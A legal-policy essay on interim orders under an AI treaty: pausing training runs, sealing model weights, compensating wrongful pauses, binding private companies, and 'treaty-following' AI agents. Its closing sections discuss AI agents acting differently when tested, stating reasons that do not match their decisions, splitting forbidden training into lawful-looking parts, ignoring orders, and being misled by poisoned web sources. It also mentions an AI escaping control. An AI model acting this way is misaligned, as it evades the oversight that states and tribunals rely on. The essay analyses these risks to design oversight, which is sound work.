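B would probably resist the pause most. It could cite a 2015 order by a special chamber of ITLOS in a dispute between Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire over their sea boundary. Côte d'Ivoire wanted Ghana to stop all oil work in the disputed area. According to ITLOS's *Special Chamber Prescribes Provisional Measures* (2015), the judges prohibited only new drilling and let work continue where drilling had already taken place, because suspending it would cost Ghana and its oil companies a great deal, and equipment left to deteriorate could pollute the sea.

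A training run differs from Ghana's existing wells because a company can stop it and restart it later from a saved copy of the model, with little damage. Developers regularly save these copies, called checkpoints, during training because chips often fail. The company's service to existing customers is more like those wells, where the chamber allowed work to continue.

Checking a pause is fairly easy if every chip is off. Scher and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras at nuclear facilities, and inspectors could seal server racks in the same way. Monitoring electrical current, which Kimpson tested on one Nvidia H200 chip, would also be easier, since any substantial current in a sealed rack would be suspicious. But if the same chips keep serving customers, the monitor must again distinguish permitted work from hidden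 training. The chamber should therefore require the company to move its customers to separate racks.

An order to preserve the weights keeps a dangerous model in existence, and the applicant may prefer to have it destroyed. But the tribunal could not reverse the destruction if the respondent later won, so it should order the model sealed and leave deletion for the final judgment.

The ICJ did something similar with electronic data in 2014. Australian intelligence officers had taken documents and data from the Canberra office of a lawyer for Timor-Leste, which was in arbitration with Australia over a treaty on the Timor Sea. Timor-Leste asked the Court to take custody of the material. The day after Timor-Leste filed, the Court's president called on Australia to do nothing that would make a later order ineffective. In March, the ICJ left the material with Australia but ordered it, by twelve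 votes to four, to keep the originals and any copies under seal.

Australia had already promised that no part of its government would use the material except for national security purposes. In *Questions relating to the Seizure and Detention of Certain Documents and Data* (2014), the ICJ presumed that Australia would keep its word, but thought the exception left a risk that the contents would reach others. B might likewise promise to lock the model away "except for national security", and the chamber should not accept that promise. It could instead order the file encrypted so that opening it requires two keys, one held by B and one by the tribunal.

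An interim order first has to ban the transfer of the model's weights. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each fill two terabytes, which someone could copy in less than 11 minutes over a 25-gigabit-per-second connection, while the training run still has weeks to go. The device proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* would record such traffic as raw evidence, but would not determine whether a transfer was allowed. It would also miss a copy that an employee carried out on a drive.

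Human sources are more useful for that, and for detecting work that the company moves elsewhere during the pause. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on AI research, including search warrants, whistleblowers and reviews of training code, though some are not ready to use. On-site inspectors are the least controversial choice. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements, and seven included them.

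ITLOS gave Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire 30 days to submit their first reports. In a dispute about a training run, the first report should be due within a day or two.

### What counts as irreparable

B's best argument against the pause is that training by itself harms nobody. The company can delete an unreleased model if A wins, so a ban on release would protect A as well as a pause would and burden B much less.

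The ICJ accepted a comparable argument in *Passage through the Great Belt (Finland v. Denmark)* (1991). Denmark was building a bridge with 65 metres of clearance over the Great Belt, a strait that leads into the Baltic Sea. Finland's shipyards built oil rigs taller than that, and Finland asked the Court to stop the work. Denmark replied that nothing would block the strait before the end of 1994, by which time the Court could have decided the case. The judges agreed and unanimously refused to stop the work. But they warned that the Court might later order Denmark to modify or dismantle the works, so Denmark was building at its own risk. The two governments settled in 1992, when Denmark paid Finland 90 million kroner.

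A finished model is harder to find and remove than a bridge that a court has ordered a state to dismantle, because undeclared copies of the model can exist. The company can also use it in secret, and its answers can help train other models. A pause therefore protects A against risks that a ban on release would not, though A would still have to persuade the judges that B could not prevent them in a less burdensome way.

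A most fears a disaster caused by the model, but nobody can say how likely that is. The Ghana case suggests that A should not try to prove that risk. Côte d'Ivoire failed to show an imminent risk of serious harm to the marine environment, and on that point the judges only ordered monitoring and told both states to act with "prudence and caution". It succeeded on the ground that the planned drilling might irreparably damage its *rights*, because no payment could restore the seabed to its earlier condition if it turned out to belong to Côte d'Ivoire. A could similarly argue that it has a right to B's compliance with the cap and that no payment would restore that right once the model existed.

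The drawback is that every breach of the cap would then count as irreparable, even a run that exceeded it by 1 percent. Asking judges to estimate the danger would be worse, because a claimant could justify almost any halt with a figure that nobody could check. A disaster costing $1 trillion, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, has an expected cost of $100 million, which is more than a 30-day halt would cost B. The states already made a judgment about danger when they chose the cap. The treaty could provide that a run at more than, say, twice the cap threatens irreparable harm, and that for smaller excesses the claimant must show why sealing the model would not be enough.

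### Paying for a wrongful pause

Suppose the inspectors had found that the engineer was mistaken and the chips were serving customers. The freeze would have delayed the company's lawful training, and someone would have to decide who should pay for the delay.

International courts have given little guidance on whether a state that obtains an interim order should have to compensate the other side if it later loses the case. When Finland asked the ICJ to stop Denmark from building a bridge, Denmark asked the Court to make Finland promise such compensation if it granted the order. The Court refused to stop the bridge, so it did not decide the question. The order against Ghana did not include such a promise. Ghana could not drill new wells in the disputed area for 29 months, until September 2017, when the chamber drew the boundary largely where Ghana wanted it.

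Clause 6 covers only direct costs. Leaving all 40,000 chips idle for 30 days would cost about $58 million in rent. The company would claim much more for the customers it lost to competitors, but such losses are hard to prove. In the Great Belt case, Finland argued that its shipyards were already losing orders because of the planned bridge. The judges rejected this argument because Finland could not identify any contract that the bridge had affected. A tribunal would also find it hard to value a lead in AI research.

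The chamber could require A to provide a bank guarantee, as ITLOS required of the Netherlands in the *Arctic Sunrise* case. But a small state could not risk $58 million on one engineer's statement. Instead, all the members could pay into a common fund that covered losses caused by a claimant's honest mistake. A claimant that hid evidence or knew its case was weak would have to pay the whole sum itself.

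A bond would deter a rich rival much less. If a month's delay to B's company were worth $500 million to companies in A, a $58 million bond would be worth losing. The chamber therefore needs other protections. It could refuse a second freeze at the same site unless the claimant had new evidence, and it could end the halt as soon as inspectors found no forbidden training, which might take only a few days. A false complaint would then delay B's company by about a week.

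Rivals might also use the process to spy. Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, both governments would approve the inspection team. Inspectors supervising a run at a declared site could not take data or storage devices out, and a team on a challenge inspection could pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. But the technical body would also have to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A company in a third country could reasonably fear that an inspection would reveal its methods to its two strongest competitors.

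The tribunal should follow the opposite rule and give A only the inspectors' answers to agreed questions. It could also bar A from using those answers outside the case, much as ITLOS barred Ghana from using its exploration data to Côte d'Ivoire's disadvantage. Nobody could verify that A's intelligence services obeyed, which is a good reason to release very little information.

### Making a private company obey

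The chamber's order binds state B, but the company has no duty to obey it until B's own law creates one. In many countries, a treaty does not create that duty by itself.

A national government may lack the power under its own law to carry out an international court's order. After Mexico won a death row case against the United States at the ICJ in 2004, President George W. Bush told state courts to carry out the judgment. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the judgment was not enforceable in American courts without an act of Congress and that the president could not make it so alone. In July 2008 the ICJ ordered the United States to prevent the execution of José Medellín and others while it considered a further request from Mexico. Texas executed Medellín three weeks later. The United States was still responsible, because a country cannot use its own law as an excuse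 for breaking a treaty.

Governments often pass the necessary laws late. Scher and colleagues cite the act by which Congress applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies. It dates from October 1998, eighteen months after the United States ratified the convention. An AI agreement should not let a state ratify until it has a law that does the following:

- names an official who must carry out an interim order within hours, if necessary by having the power cut off;
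- covers the developer, its subsidiaries and any cloud company whose chips it rents;
- sets penalties large enough to outweigh the value of a finished model;
- lets the company challenge the order in court, but keeps the pause in force until the court has ruled.

The last item would be the most controversial, because a judge in B might think the order violated the company's constitutional rights. American law also requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, an issue Scher and colleagues discuss in connection with moving chips into monitored sites. A temporary pause might not count as a taking, since the Supreme Court held in 2002 that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically one. If B did owe the company money, B could try to recover it from A under clause 6.

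States are not normally responsible for everything private companies do, but they must take reasonable care to stop companies from harming other states. ITLOS told Ghana to take "all necessary steps to ensure" that nobody under its control drilled new wells. Under an order worded like this, B might argue that it had taken all the necessary steps and that the company had deceived it. B can cut off the electricity to a data centre on its own territory, so the order should simply require that no training takes place there.

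B has much less control over copies abroad. If the company keeps one in State C and C has joined the agreement, A could ask for a second order against C. The process would be quicker if the treaty required every member to freeze any copy that an order identified. If C has not joined, B can still make the company delete the copy or cut off access to it, as long as the company controls that copy.

Once a model's weights are public, no order can retrieve them. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using such models, and focus on preventing large modifications by limiting further training. A tribunal could also try to prevent large modifications by ordering members to keep the model out of their large data centres.

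Jon Truby, a legal scholar, considers a worse case, in which a superintelligent system has escaped human control. The Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* summarises his call for a UN-backed plan with agreed warning signs, shutdown measures and a single authorised channel for communicating with the system. A tribunal could do little directly in such an emergency, because its orders are addressed to states and no state would control the system. But it could still order states to carry out shutdown measures they had already agreed on.

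### Could AI agents carry out the order?

AI agents, as well as B's officials, might have to obey the order. These systems carry out tasks with little supervision and may soon do much of a government's work. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build agents that loyally follow instructions but refuse any act that would breach a particular treaty. Otherwise, an agent that is loyal to its government but indifferent to the law might break a treaty without being told to, and other states could not tell this from a deliberate breach. If each state could show that its agents would refuse, states might trust each other enough to accept less intrusive monitoring.

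Before adopting a goal or taking an action, such an agent would look for treaty provisions that the action might breach. It would consider the plausible readings of each and, if the text was unclear, consult other rules of international law or the rulings of a designated tribunal. It would then estimate how likely a breach was. If the risk was higher than the treaty allowed, the agent would refuse and might suggest a lawful alternative.

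*Treaty-Following AI* gives the tribunal an important role in interpreting the treaty, because no treaty can cover every situation in advance. States could create a special court or arbitral body with the final say on what the treaty means. Its rulings would form case law for the AI agents to consult, and it could also rule on hypothetical cases before anything went wrong. The agents' interpretations would then depend on human judgment. If the tribunal drifted from what the states had intended, the agents' behaviour would too, and some states might eventually withdraw.

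An interim order is in some ways easier for an AI agent to follow than a treaty. The order in the invented case names a data centre, a forbidden activity and an end date. Within seconds, and long before an official in B had read the order, an agent that schedules the site's computing could find it in an official register and refuse to start any training job or to copy the weights.

But the proposal concentrates on agents that states deploy, and a private company's agents run this data centre. B would have to require by law that companies use treaty-following agents too, and *Treaty-Following AI* suggests a treaty could demand this. The proposal's definition also covers only refusing a new task, not stopping one that is already running, although the proposal allows for treaties that compel agents to act. An AI agreement would need to state that agents must end a forbidden job when an order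 arrives.

B's objection to jurisdiction creates a harder problem. *Treaty-Following AI* expects states to want their agents to favour any defensible reading that suits the state, as government lawyers do. B's agent could then defensibly conclude that the tribunal had no jurisdiction and that its order was void. To prevent this, the treaty would have to instruct agents to obey every order until the tribunal cancelled it. A defence ministry might find that even less acceptable than the tribunal, because the ministry could no longer choose to disobey in an emergency.

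Someone could also forge an order to shut down a rival's data centre. Agents that searched the internet for legal sources would be easy to mislead. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a pro-Russian network that produced up to 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence chatbots, and tests in which leading chatbots repeated its false stories at least a third of the time. The agents should therefore accept orders only from a register that the tribunal signs digitally.

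A would need some assurance that B's agents were treaty-following. One suggestion is to connect them to a certified server that compares samples of their legal reasoning with that of an independent agent. However, agents may behave well only when they know someone is testing them, and the reasons they write down are not always the ones that produced their decisions. A team of agents could also split a forbidden run into parts that each looked lawful. *Treaty-Following AI* judged the agents of its time too unreliable for the scheme, but expected better ones to make it workable.

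If state B's AI agent ignored the order and continued training, B could not easily blame the software. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that an agent's acts should count as the acts of the state that deploys it, because that state supplies the agent's computing power and can switch it off. The treaty could extend this rule to agents that companies run on B's territory.

For now, AI agents would be most useful for carrying out the less burdensome orders, such as keeping logs, blocking transfers and drafting the weekly reports. An engineer at the company could still start a training run by hand, so the pause in training would continue to depend on inspectors and on an official who could cut the power.
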